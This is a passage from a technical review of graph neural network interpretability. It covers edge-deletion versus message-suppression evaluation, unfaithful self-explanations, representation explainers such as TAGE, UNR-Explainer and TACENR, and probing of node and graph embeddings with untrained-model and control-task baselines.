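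Perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible goal either, because a useful explanation has to leave out parts of the graph that matter a little. The same paper proves that if a network is injective, meaning it never gives different neighbourhoods the same vector, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the entire neighbourhood from which the network computes it. Retraining the network with different weights wouldn't change that explanation, so it contains no information about what the network learned.

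### What removing an edge means

Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two ways of deleting an edge. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, including node degrees. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets the message it carries to zero.

Suppressing a message and deleting its edge can have quite different effects, as the six-node graph shows. If every node starts with the number 1, the weighted sum for node *c* in the first layer of a GCN is 1.08. Suppressing the message from *d* subtracts its weight of 0.25 and leaves 0.83. Deleting the edge *c*–*d* also lowers *c*'s degree, which raises the weights of *c*'s remaining messages, so the sum falls only to 1.00. The edge therefore looks about three times as important under suppression. The two operations always agree in GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors without such weights.

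An explainer also changes the model's input or messages while it builds an explanation, so the choice between the two arises in both building and checking explanations. Di Mauro and colleagues tested both options on nine graph-classification datasets with three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2, which weights messages by attention. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. For up to 50 graphs per network, they ranked the edges once with structural changes and once with message changes. Both rankings used Integrated Gradients, a method that turns edges up gradually from zero and adds up the effect on the output. They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges in each ranking, using each type of change, and measured the area under the curve of output changes.

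In nine of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it. With GCN on BA-MultiShapes, for instance, the structural ranking led by 1.49 under structural deletion and trailed by 1.63 under suppression. In the nine GIN combinations, which served as controls, the two operations differed by less than 0.00001, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

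The mask in PyTorch Geometric's implementation of GNNExplainer acts on messages, so evaluating it by deleting edges mixes message suppression with structural deletion. The score of a fixed GNNExplainer ranking depended on the operation in seven of 11 combinations, and in no consistent direction. On BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger area for the raw class score, but structural deletion did for the probability. GNNExplainer's rankings were also unstable, so a single run is weak evidence about any one prediction. Restarting it on the same graph often gave weakly correlated results, and in a separate pilot the rankings hadn't reliably settled after up to 1,600 rounds of training.

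Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either operation is correct. Structural deletion is suited to asking what would happen if two atoms had no bond, and suppression to asking what a particular message contributes. Their results cover only graph classification, and all three usable GATv2 combinations are on molecules, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

### Explanations that pass without explaining

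Some networks produce their own explanations. An extractor chooses part of the graph, and a classifier predicts from that part alone. Even so, the explanation may not be faithful to what the model used. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, doubted that this design ensures faithfulness, because their results varied a great deal between datasets. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that such explanations can be badly unfaithful.

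In their simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "blue majority". Its predictions are perfect, but the explanation for each is a node that occurs in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for five existing architectures, such solutions can reach the best possible value of the training objective, so training doesn't rule them out.

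To test whether faithfulness metrics would catch such explanations, they trained three kinds of network to give irrelevant ones on four datasets. These networks were about as accurate as normal ones, and in 11 of 12 cases their explanations closely matched the intended irrelevant parts. They then tested the explanations with up to 50 changes per graph. Under a sufficiency metric, an explanation was rejected if any allowed change outside it altered the prediction. Under Fid+, an explanation was rejected if removing it left the prediction the same. Every explanation was bad by design, so a good metric should reject nearly all of them. The table gives the percentage rejected for one of the networks, SMGNN.

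| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | RFid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 88 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 59 | 5 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | 8 | 44 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

RFid− deletes random edges outside the explanation, and Suf replaces the explanation's surroundings with those from a different graph. In the example with coloured nodes, RFid− detects nothing, because deleting edges doesn't change how many nodes are red or blue and so never changes the prediction. Fid− fails when the explanation is the green node, because a graph with no red or blue nodes is a tie, and the extractor selects green again.

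EST is the new metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose. It keeps the explanation, adds back any selection from the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in output:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here *f* is the whole model and *d* measures the difference between two outputs. Adding back blue nodes without the red ones changes the output from green to violet, which reveals the trick. EST still missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets, although trying more selections raised the share it caught to about 65%. It can also reject a good explanation because an altered graph is unlike those the model was trained on, and it can't detect irrelevant parts added to an otherwise sufficient explanation.

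A metric that rejected every explanation would get the top score on this test, so results on ordinary networks matter too. On the digit images, EST rejected only 2.4% of the explanations from a normally trained GSAT, which did pick out the digit. It rejected 99.5% of those from a normally trained SMGNN, which highlighted the background and still classified 87% of the images correctly. So networks can give useless explanations even when nobody intends them to. However, the researchers had tuned these networks to give short explanations, and the rejection rates could be lower with other settings.

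In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose explanations closely matched what people expect but whose predictions also relied on attributes missing from the explanations. Checking whether the explanations recovered the expected motif would not have revealed this reliance.

Another possible check is to run a self-explaining network again on its own explanation. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that the second explanation often differs from the first, mainly on unimportant edges whose scores depend on their surroundings. They lower the scores of edges that change between runs, which takes about 4–6% more computation. This can clean up a roughly correct explanation, but consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. For example, in the coloured graphs, an extractor that receives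 only the green node returns the green node.

### Lessons for testing interpretation methods

Methods that score what a set of vectors contains are hard to check for the same reason as explanations of predictions, which is that there is usually no known answer to compare with. Planting a pattern in the graph, like the houses in BA-Shapes, may not provide one. The network may not use the pattern, and the vectors may not contain it, so a fair test has to control the vectors themselves.

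Tests of metrics and interpretation methods should also include answers known to be wrong. According to Azzolin and colleagues, researchers had validated faithfulness metrics by comparing them with expected explanations or with progressively randomized ones, but rarely with explanations known to be false. An interpretation method likewise needs to be tested on relations absent from the vectors, because it may give them high scores as well as the relation that is present.

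The GIN controls are worth copying because they can expose mistakes in the code. In theory, the two operations must agree on GIN, so any gap would have revealed a mistake before anyone interpreted the other results. Interpretation methods can be checked in a similar way. For example, if a score depends only on distances between vectors, rotating all the vectors must leave it unchanged.

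## Can one explain why a node's representation is what it is?

To explain a prediction, a method can track the probability of the predicted class, but a node's representation is a vector and has no such single number to track. Deleting almost any nearby edge changes the vector a little. *UNR-Explainer* (Kang, Han and Park, 2024) points out that every such edge would therefore be an explanation if any change were enough. Methods that explain representations need a rule for which changes matter. Researchers have tried rules based on the information in chosen coordinates, a node's nearest neighbours among the vectors, its similarity to one other node, and its similarity to many. Each rule produces explanations, but it is harder to show that they are right.

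### Coordinates without a task

*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents TAGE, a method designed for stored vectors that serve many downstream tasks, sometimes dozens. TAGE needs training only once, and the user then specifies which coordinates to explain, whereas PGExplainer, which trains a network to score edges, needs separate training for every task.

The specification is a condition vector *p* with one number per coordinate. To explain a single coordinate, the user sets its entry to 1 and the rest to 0. To explain a classifier's prediction, TAGE computes how strongly each coordinate raises the probability of the predicted class and uses those values, with negative ones set to zero. A small neural network then takes *p*, the vectors of an edge's two end nodes and the vector of the target node, and gives the edge an importance score. The training objective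 is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_p\big[\,\mathrm{MI}\big(p \otimes \mathcal{E}(G),\; p \otimes \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{T}_\theta(p, G))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the model that produces the vectors, $\mathcal{T}_\theta(p,G)$ is the subgraph that the explainer selects, and ⊗ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, which removes coordinates where *p* is zero. MI is mutual information, or how much one vector reveals about the other. It is too hard to compute directly, so Xie and colleagues use a contrastive substitute that rewards the explainer when a node's vector from the subgraph resembles the same node's original vector more than it resembles other nodes' vectors. A penalty keeps the subgraph small. Since there is no task at this stage, they draw *p* at random during training from a distribution in which most values are near zero and a few are large, as in the gradients of real classifiers.

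In the main test, Xie and colleagues did use classifiers, and they scored the explanations with a version of Fid+. On four molecule tasks, a single TAGE explainer scored between 0.19 and 0.60, and PGExplainer, trained separately for each task, between 0.18 and 0.47. PGExplainer rarely worked on a molecule task it wasn't trained for. But on a fraud-detection graph, PGExplainer scored higher for sellers when it was trained on buyers (0.55) than when it was trained on sellers (0.32). TAGE's clearest advantage is speed. Explaining all 121 tasks on a graph of proteins would take an estimated 0.83 days with TAGE and 10.7 with PGExplainer.

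Xie and colleagues suggest that TAGE does better because very different vectors can lead a classifier to the same prediction, so matching vectors is a stricter target than matching predictions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also report only the better-explained of the two classes for each method, so the scores overstate how well every method does.

High fidelity shows that the selected edges matter to the classifiers, but not that TAGE correctly explains single coordinates, which is all it can do when there is no classifier. The evidence for single coordinates is a set of pictures in which TAGE highlights different parts of a molecule for different coordinates. An easy and direct check would be to remove the edges highlighted for one coordinate and see whether that coordinate changes more than the others.

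### Edges that hold a node in place

Kang and colleagues look for a small set of edges whose removal gives a node different nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Their measure for a subgraph $G_s$ and a target node *v* is

$$\text{Importance} = \frac{\big|\,\text{kNN}(f(G), v) \setminus \text{kNN}(f(G - G_s), v)\,\big|}{k}$$

where *f* produces the vectors and kNN returns the *k* nodes closest to *v*. In the invented vectors for the six-node graph, the two nodes nearest to *a* are *b* and *c*. If removing an edge left *c* and *d* as the nearest two, *a* would have lost one of its two original neighbours, and the Importance of that edge would be 0.5.

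There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so UNR-Explainer uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries paths from the target node and returns more often to those that score well. Kang and colleagues prove that the usual rule for choosing the next step never ranks returning to the previous node above moving to a different one, so the search tends to move away from the target. They add a 20% chance of jumping back to the target. On Cora, this cut the average search time from 8.1 to 4.6 seconds per node and left Importance almost unchanged. The search stops when Importance reaches 1 or after a set number of steps, and returns the smallest of the best subgraphs.

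These are the averages on Cora:

| Edges removed | Number of edges | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by UNR-Explainer | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Two random edges at the target node | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| A random walk that keeps returning to the target | 3.8 | 0.61 |
| Chosen by TAGE | 5.4 | 0.48 |

UNR-Explainer leads partly because its search maximizes the quantity that the table reports, while TAGE was designed for a different objective. The second row is more informative. Removing two random links from a Cora paper, which has about four, replaces two thirds of its nearest neighbours. Much of the effect may therefore come from cutting a node off from its surroundings, regardless of which edges are removed. Importance also ignores distance, so if a node's fifth and sixth neighbours are almost equally close, a tiny shift that swaps them can count as much as a large one.

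On BA-Shapes, explanations can be checked against the planted houses, without relying on Importance. UNR-Explainer had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.29, while two random edges at the target had 0.94 and 0.31. Kang and colleagues write that their method has the highest recall on this graph, but in their own table it does not. Recovering the house is a poor test here anyway, because an explanation with 1.9 edges can't recover more than about a third of a house with six, and a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set need not return the whole house.

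New neighbours don't necessarily change the results of a downstream task. On Cora, the deletions' effect on the model's top-five link predictions scored only 0.051, though the best alternative scored just 0.023. Clusters changed more. The share of a Cora paper's 20 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own cluster fell from 87% to 32% after the deletions. In a network of co-authors at the NIPS conference, removing the edges that UNR-Explainer found moved Caglar Gulcehre from Yoshua Bengio's cluster to that of Nicolas Heess, who works mainly on reinforcement learning. Those edges are a readable answer to why Gulcehre was in Bengio's cluster, as long as the question is about his co-authors.

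### Why two nodes are similar

A search engine for papers might rank *q* as the paper most similar to *p*, and a user might ask why. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (Daza, Chu and colleagues, 2023) compares two established ways to explain the cosine similarity of two vectors by giving each edge a value. One learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 based on mutual information, as GNNExplainer does for predictions. The other takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to each edge, so its values can be positive or negative.

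The sign of a message's effect matters when explaining similarities. If each node of the six-node graph starts with a vector that marks only its own identity, and one GCN layer computes the weighted sums, the cosine similarity of *a* and *d* is 0.24. All of it comes from *c*, which sends a message to both. Suppressing *c*'s message to *d* lowers the similarity to 0. Suppressing *e*'s message to *d* raises it to 0.29, because that message adds a component to *d*'s vector that *a*'s vector lacks. Both messages are relevant, but a mask with values between 0 and 1 cannot show that one raises the similarity and the other lowers it.

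Daza and colleagues changed the graphs according to each kind of explanation and measured how the similarity changed. The gradients had three advantages over the masks. Selecting edges by their gradients changed the similarity in a predictable direction, the effects of keeping a set of edges and discarding it overlapped little, and most of the edges in an explanation could be removed without losing the effect. This test is more direct than TAGE's because it measures the same similarity that the explanation is about. But one pair of nodes is little evidence of a node's position as a whole.

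### TACENR

Papanikou and Pitoura compare a node with many others at once, and explain its position by properties such as degree instead of by edges. Their method, TACENR, measures the similarity between the target node *v* and every other node, and keeps only the most similar and least similar ones as the contrast set $S_v$. When they tested different mixes of the two, the set contained a tenth of the graph's nodes, and 20% similar and 80% dissimilar nodes worked best for unsupervised vectors. In a graph of 2,500 nodes, that would be 50 similar nodes and 200 dissimilar ones.

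The similarity is a weighted cosine,

$$sim(z_v, z_u) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, z_v^{(j)} z_u^{(j)}}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\, (z_v^{(j)})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\, (z_u^{(j)})^2}}$$

where $z_v^{(j)}$ is coordinate *j* of *v*'s vector. For unsupervised vectors, the weight $w_j$ is the variance of that coordinate over all nodes, on the reasoning that a coordinate which hardly varies can't tell nodes apart. Weighting has a cost that Papanikou and Pitoura don't discuss. Rotating all the vectors leaves the ordinary cosine unchanged, but it changes the weights. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 2.5, and the weighting disappears. Two sets of node2vec vectors that fit the walks equally well could therefore get different explanations.

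TACENR then fits a simple model *g*, by default a linear regression, that predicts the similarities from a list of features:

$$\min_g \sum_{u \in S_v} \mathcal{L}\big(sim(z_v, z_u),\; g(h_{v,u})\big)$$

TACENR's features are the node attributes, a few structural properties and a measure of proximity. The default structural properties are degree, the average degree of the neighbours, the number of triangles, the clustering coefficient (the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are linked) and the neighbours' average clustering coefficient. The proximity measure is the standard deviation of personalized PageRank scores, which measure how often a random walk that keeps restarting at one node visits each of the others. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. A large coefficient for triangles, for instance, would mean that triangles help separate the nodes that resemble *v* from those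 that don't.

The weights were useful only for choosing the contrast set. Using the weighted similarity as the prediction target made the linear model worse.

### Whose features enter the regression?

The formula for the features is ambiguous in a way that affects what an explanation means. Papanikou and Pitoura print it as

$$h_{v,u} = [\,x_v \circ s_v \circ p_{v,u}\,]$$

where *x* stands for attributes, *s* for structural properties, *p* for proximity, and ∘ joins the lists. Taken literally, the attributes and structural properties are those of the target node *v*. But *v* is the same in every row of the regression, so these features would never vary, and a regression can't give credit to a constant. TACENR does report importance for degree and for attributes, so the formula can't be a complete description. Elsewhere, Papanikou and Pitoura write that the method captures how "feature differences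 between nodes" translate into similarity, which suggests that the other node's features enter in some form.

The regression could naturally use either a feature's value at the other node or the gap between the two nodes' values, and these can give different explanations. For example, say the target has degree 10, nodes with degrees 9 and 11 have a similarity of 0.9 to it, and nodes with degrees 1 and 19 have a similarity of 0.1. If the regression uses the other node's degree, the coefficient is exactly 0, because similarity rises and then falls as degree increases. If it uses the gap, the coefficient is −0.1 per unit, and degree explains all the variation in similarity. For attributes that are only 0 or 1, such as the words in Cora, the choice affects only the sign of a coefficient. The choice therefore matters most for the structural features, which are the part of TACENR that other explainers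 lack.

### How well the checks support it

Papanikou and Pitoura explained vectors from five models on BA-Shapes. For nodes in the houses, degree and triangles were among the most important features for most models. For nodes in the random base graph, PageRank dominated. They read this as evidence that the models learn one structural rule for houses and another for the base. The result fits role2vec, which is designed to encode roles. But node2vec's explanations also featured degree and triangles, although its objective rewards proximity. Papanikou and Pitoura attribute this to random walks that stay inside a house. That may be right, but if role-like features count as a success for both kinds of model, it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

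They also compared TACENR with GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, GraphSVX and COMBINEX on 200 nodes per graph. For each node, they removed attributes in order of importance, measured how far the predicted class's probability had fallen after each removal, and averaged these falls. For example, if the probability is down by 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 after one, two and three removals, the score at rank three is 0.25. TACENR scored highest in most cases, often level with GNNExplainer or GraphSVX. On the protein graph, the methods barely beat removing attributes in random order. The abstract's claim that TACENR "performs comparably" fits these results better than the conclusion's claim that it consistently outperforms the others.

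In a further test, Papanikou and Pitoura added ten random attributes to every node of the citation graphs and three to every node of the protein graph, retrained the networks, and counted how many random attributes appeared in the explanations. TACENR and COMBINEX included the fewest, usually close to none. This is easy to achieve on Cora, where ten attributes picked blindly from 1,443 would include a random one only about 7% of the time. The test also works only if the networks did not use the random attributes. A network that fits its training nodes perfectly, as the GCN on Cora did, may have used some of them, and a correct explanation should then include those.

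Neither comparison tests what is new about TACENR. Both used a supervised variant restricted to node attributes, because the rival methods explain predictions and have no structural features. The explanations of unsupervised vectors were judged by whether they matched expectations, as on BA-Shapes, and by the regression's error. The mean squared errors between actual and predicted similarity on Cora are as follows.

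| Model | Without weights | With variance weights | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.073 | 0.066 | below 0.0001 |
| role2vec | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.02 |
| node2vec | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| GAT | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.6 |

Only the GCN's improvement is large enough to matter, and even that is hard to interpret. The weights change which nodes are in the contrast set, so the two columns report results for different regression problems, and the second problem may be easier.

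The same difficulty affects the choice of how to mix similar and dissimilar nodes. Suppose every similar node has a similarity of 0.9 and every dissimilar one 0.1. A model that always predicts the average has an error of 0.16 on an even mix, but only 0.10 on a mix of 20% and 80%, whichever group is larger. Papanikou and Pitoura tried five mixes and found the lowest errors at the most uneven ones, with 20% similar nodes for unsupervised vectors and 80% for supervised ones. They attribute this to the way each kind of vector clusters, but the lower error of a constant prediction on uneven mixes could produce much of the same pattern. Reporting that error next to each result would distinguish these explanations.

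Even a low error wouldn't show which features are important. On Cora, the regression has over 1,400 coefficients and only about 250 nodes to fit them to, so many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, had an error of 0.065 for the GCN, almost the same as plain regression's 0.066. Another variant, which first selects at most 100 features, had an error of 0.007 for the GCN but did much worse than plain regression for the GAT. The features identified as important can differ between these models. Papanikou and Pitoura prefer plain regression because it gives every feature a coefficient.

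UNR-Explainer, like other methods that remove edges, changes the graph and observes the result, while TACENR finds features that correlate with similarity, whether or not they caused it. Structural features are hard to test by intervention, because changing a node's clustering coefficient requires adding or removing edges, which changes other features too. Attributes are easier to test. Since node2vec never receives them, any importance that TACENR gives to a word in a node2vec vector must come from correlation with the graph's links. The size of that importance would show how much the same kind of correlation could inflate the scores for a GCN.

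## Can a property of a node be read off its representation?

TACENR's regression describes one node at a time, whereas a probe covers all the nodes together. A probe is a small model that predicts a property chosen in advance, such as a node's degree, from the node's vector alone. Lin and colleagues call this approach property classification, and it scores low in their planted test. Probes take little compute to train and work on any model's vectors, but a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what that model learned.

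### Training a probe

Suppose a GCN has given each of Cora's 2,708 papers a vector of 64 numbers, and someone wants to know whether these vectors contain information about degree. They first freeze the vectors, so that training the probe can't alter them, and use the graph to label each paper by a property such as whether it has more than four links. They then train a logistic regression as the probe on the vectors and labels of 2,000 papers, and use it to predict the labels of the other 708. If it gets far more of these right than guessing would, the vectors contain some information about degree.

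If the property is a number, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{probe}}}{E_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{probe}}$ is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the same sum for a rule that predicts the average value for every node. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On nodes outside the training set, a probe can do worse than this rule and score below 0.

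The form of the probe matters too. In the invented vectors for the six-node graph, a linear probe can tell the two triangles apart by the first coordinate. It can't pick out the degree-3 nodes, *c* and *d*, because they lie at (1, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), inside the rectangle formed by the other four nodes. No straight line gets more than four of the six nodes right, the same as answering "degree 2" every time. But a probe that can square its inputs succeeds, since $(z_1 - 2)^2$ is 1 for *c* and *d* and 4 for the rest. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the model.

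### The first probes of node vectors

In 2017, Bonner and colleagues proposed judging embeddings by how well the graph's features can be reconstructed from them. Dalmia, J and Gupta took a similar approach in *Towards Interpretation of Node Embeddings* (2018). According to *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through $n$-order Proximity Neighbourhoods* (2024), Dalmia and colleagues used a prediction task to test whether embeddings from several models encode PageRank, degree, closeness centrality and clustering coefficients.

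In *Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings*, Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 work. They probed the vectors of single nodes in six graphs. The vectors came from DeepWalk, node2vec (with two settings), a method that embeds nodes in a hyperbolic disk, and SDNE, a network that compresses and reconstructs each node's row of the adjacency matrix. They tested seven properties, ranging from degree to betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths pass through a node. Most nodes have low values for these properties and a few have very high ones, so Bonner and colleagues took logarithms and divided each property into six classes.

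They compared five kinds of probe on a Facebook graph of 4,039 people. The table gives the accuracy of the most accurate probe in each case. The last column is calculated from the percentage gains they report.

| Vectors | Property | Best probe | Always naming the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Degree | 0.339 | 0.300 |
| DeepWalk | Triangles | 0.344 | 0.303 |
| DeepWalk | Eigenvector centrality | 0.630 | 0.307 |
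| SDNE | Degree | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| SDNE | Triangles | 0.300 | 0.303 |
| SDNE | Eigenvector centrality | 0.316 | 0.307 |

When predicting degree from SDNE's vectors, the best probe was 59% more accurate than picking classes at random, but slightly less accurate than always predicting the most common class. Bonner and colleagues treat a gain over every kind of guessing as strong evidence that the vectors approximate a property. DeepWalk's vectors meet that standard for all three properties, but by a wide margin only for eigenvector centrality, which also had the most consistently good results across their graphs.

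*Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (2021) found a different ranking for vectors designed to capture roles, which captured degree and PageRank better than betweenness and clustering. Gogoglou, Bruss and Hines (2019), in *On the Interpretability and Evaluation of Graph Representation Learning*, predicted which community a node belongs to from random-walk vectors, and scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on three graphs. They scored only 0.35 to 0.42 when predicting outside labels, such as bloggers' interests, on the two graphs that had them. But the two tasks aren't equally hard, because the blog graph has six communities and 39 interest categories, and a blogger can belong to several categories.

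### Probes of graph neural networks

*Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraphProbe, a method with three probes. The first gives a two-layer network the vectors of two nodes and trains it to predict which node has the higher centrality. The second learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance between $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$ matches the number of edges separating nodes *i* and *j*, using only pairs at most three edges apart. The third has no parameters and checks whether graphs with similar vectors also have similar structure.

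They applied these probes to nine methods on six datasets. On Cora, with random numbers in place of the papers' words, the scores for eigenvector centrality were 75.1 for GAT, 73.6 for GCN and 57.5 for node2vec. The control, an ordinary neural network that doesn't use the links, scored 57.4, so node2vec's score is no evidence that its vectors encode centrality. GAT's score is nearly 18 points above the control.

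Some of the other scores are hard to explain. On the Flickr graph, the GCN scored 50.0, which is chance level for a question with two answers, and the control scored 23.1. If these are accuracies on balanced pairs, reversing all of the control probe's answers would give 76.9%. On Cora, the control predicted research areas with 52.4% accuracy, against 53.4% with the papers' real words, even though a network with no links and only random numbers for each paper has no basis for classifying papers outside its training set. Either some other information reached the control or the scores include papers it trained on.

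Zhao and colleagues validate the probes by checking whether they rank the methods in the same order as downstream accuracy does. For node classification, the centrality probes roughly matched that order but the distance probe didn't, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that it may be inappropriate for that task. Agreement with downstream accuracy isn't a good test of a probe, because vectors can encode distances without being useful for classification, and if such agreement were the goal, one could measure the accuracy directly.

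The next two studies probe whole graphs. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) trained six models to predict an energy gap in molecules. It then applied linear probes to one vector per molecule, fitting them on 100,000 molecules and testing them on 20,000 others. Some probes predicted whether a molecule contained particular functional groups, which are small substructures, such as benzene rings, with characteristic chemical behaviour. The mean ROC AUC over these groups, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.925 for the GCN, 0.799 for GIN, and between 0.965 and 0.996 for the four transformer-based models.

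Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, built 2,000 artificial graphs by attaching a three-by-three grid, a five-node house, or both to a random base. The network had to recognize the graphs that contained both. Linear probes predicted the number of squares (cycles of four nodes) better than any other property. On ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug compounds labelled as toxic or not, the property predicted best from a trained GIN's representations was average degree, with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

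### What an untrained network scores

Graphormer, one of the transformers that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested, scored 0.965 for functional groups. Its training data was entirely chemical, so it may have learned to recognize these groups during training. To check this, Akhondzadeh and colleagues built untrained versions of all six models with random weights and probed their vectors in the same way.

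| Model | Functional groups, trained | Functional groups, untrained | 3D shape, trained | 3D shape, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.417 | −0.279 |
| TokenGT | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.589 | 0.083 |
| GRPE | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.610 | 0.186 |
| GraphGPS | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.505 | 0.541 |
| GCN | 0.925 | 0.905 | no result | no result |
| GIN | 0.799 | 0.897 | −139.4 | −0.552 |

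The untrained Graphormer scored 0.975, so training can't explain the result. The input explains part of it. Adding up the raw features of a molecule's atoms, without any network, gives 0.844, partly because those features already record whether an atom is in a ring. Graphormer's random layers mix the features in a way that makes the groups easier to read. Training did make the shape of molecules easier to read. It raised Graphormer's $R^2$ for 3D properties, such as how far a molecule departs from a sphere, from −0.279 to 0.417, even though the model received only the molecules' graphs.

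GIN's score of −139.4 is the result of a failed fit and gives little evidence about what information GIN's vectors contain, since a probe that ignored the vectors and always predicted the average would have scored 0. The differences of 0.01 in the functional-group columns are also too small to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary between random initializations.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing with an untrained network shows what training added. But if the property were religious practice, as in the concert example, its presence in the vectors would be a privacy problem whether or not training put it there. The right comparison would then be with guessing, and 0.965 would be worrying.

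### Properties that come along with others

A probe can succeed on a property because the vectors contain something related to it. The artificial graphs of Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues are simple enough to work this out exactly. A grid has four squares, a house has one and the random base has none, so the number of squares is

$$s = 4g + h$$

where *g* and *h* are 1 if the graph contains a grid or a house and 0 otherwise. A network could solve the task with one detector for grids and another for houses. A linear probe would then predict the number of squares perfectly, by multiplying the first detector's output by four and adding the second's. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues describe counting squares as necessary for the task, but this network never counts them.

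A vector that contains only the final answer would still get a good probing score. Suppose half of the graphs contain both patterns, a quarter only a grid and a quarter only a house. The best prediction from the answer alone is 5 squares for "both" and 2.5 for the rest, which has an $R^2$ of 0.58. This may also be why the networks' accuracy and their highest probing score had a correlation of 0.992. When a network solves the task better, the answer is easier to predict from its vectors, and so is anything related to the answer.

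Properties of molecules overlap as well. Density, another of the best-predicted properties on ClinTox, is the average degree divided by one less than the number of atoms. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' comparison with raw features shows how much such overlaps can matter. Trained Graphormer vectors predicted a molecule's radius of gyration, a measure of its spatial extent, with an $R^2$ of 0.489, but sums of raw atom features predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.827. Larger molecules have larger sums and usually larger radii, so size alone probably explains much of the raw features' accuracy. For asphericity, a measure of shape, the $R^2$ was 0.152 with raw features and 0.376 with Graphormer, which is better evidence that the network encodes something about shape.

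For single nodes, the most important confounder is location. A node's eigenvector centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities, so it tends to be similar among nodes in the same dense region. DeepWalk's vectors place such nodes near each other. A probe could therefore learn which regions of the embedding space have high centrality, even if the vectors encoded only a node's location in the graph. Bonner and colleagues conclude that the embeddings approximate eigenvector centrality, but their results fit equally well with the embeddings encoding only location. That would also explain why degree, which can differ a great deal between neighbours, was so much harder to predict.

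Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried to isolate a property by removing one functional group from each of many molecules, filling the gaps with hydrogen, and comparing the vectors before and after. For the nitro group, the vectors changed in much the same direction, and a linear probe separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.99. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because the rest of the molecule stays the same. But removing a nitro group also removes a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, so a network that only counted atoms would produce consistent changes too. Removing other parts that contain the same atoms would help show whether the network represents the nitro group or only counts atoms.

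### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the vectors. In principle, a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, as long as the vectors still identify the input. Ordinary mutual information has the same problem, because processing data can't add information about a property, so the raw graph always contains at least as much as any vector computed from it. But a model can change how easily a limited probe extracts that information.

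Linear probes can also be too flexible when there are few nodes. With vectors of 128 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels on 105 nodes, about 80% of the airports in the Brazil graph. Testing the probe on other nodes shows whether it has only memorized labels, but not whether it has learned which label is common in each region.

Researchers who study language models check for this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them, the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. The selectivity of the probe is

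$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

If a probe predicts the real property with 90% accuracy and random labels with 85%, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success may come from its own capacity to learn.

The random labels need some structure that the probe can learn. If every node gets an independent random label, the test nodes' labels are unpredictable, and the control scores at chance however flexible the probe is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of entire sequences. On a task with two answers, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. This control rules out some errors in the procedure, but it would not detect a probe that relies on a related property.

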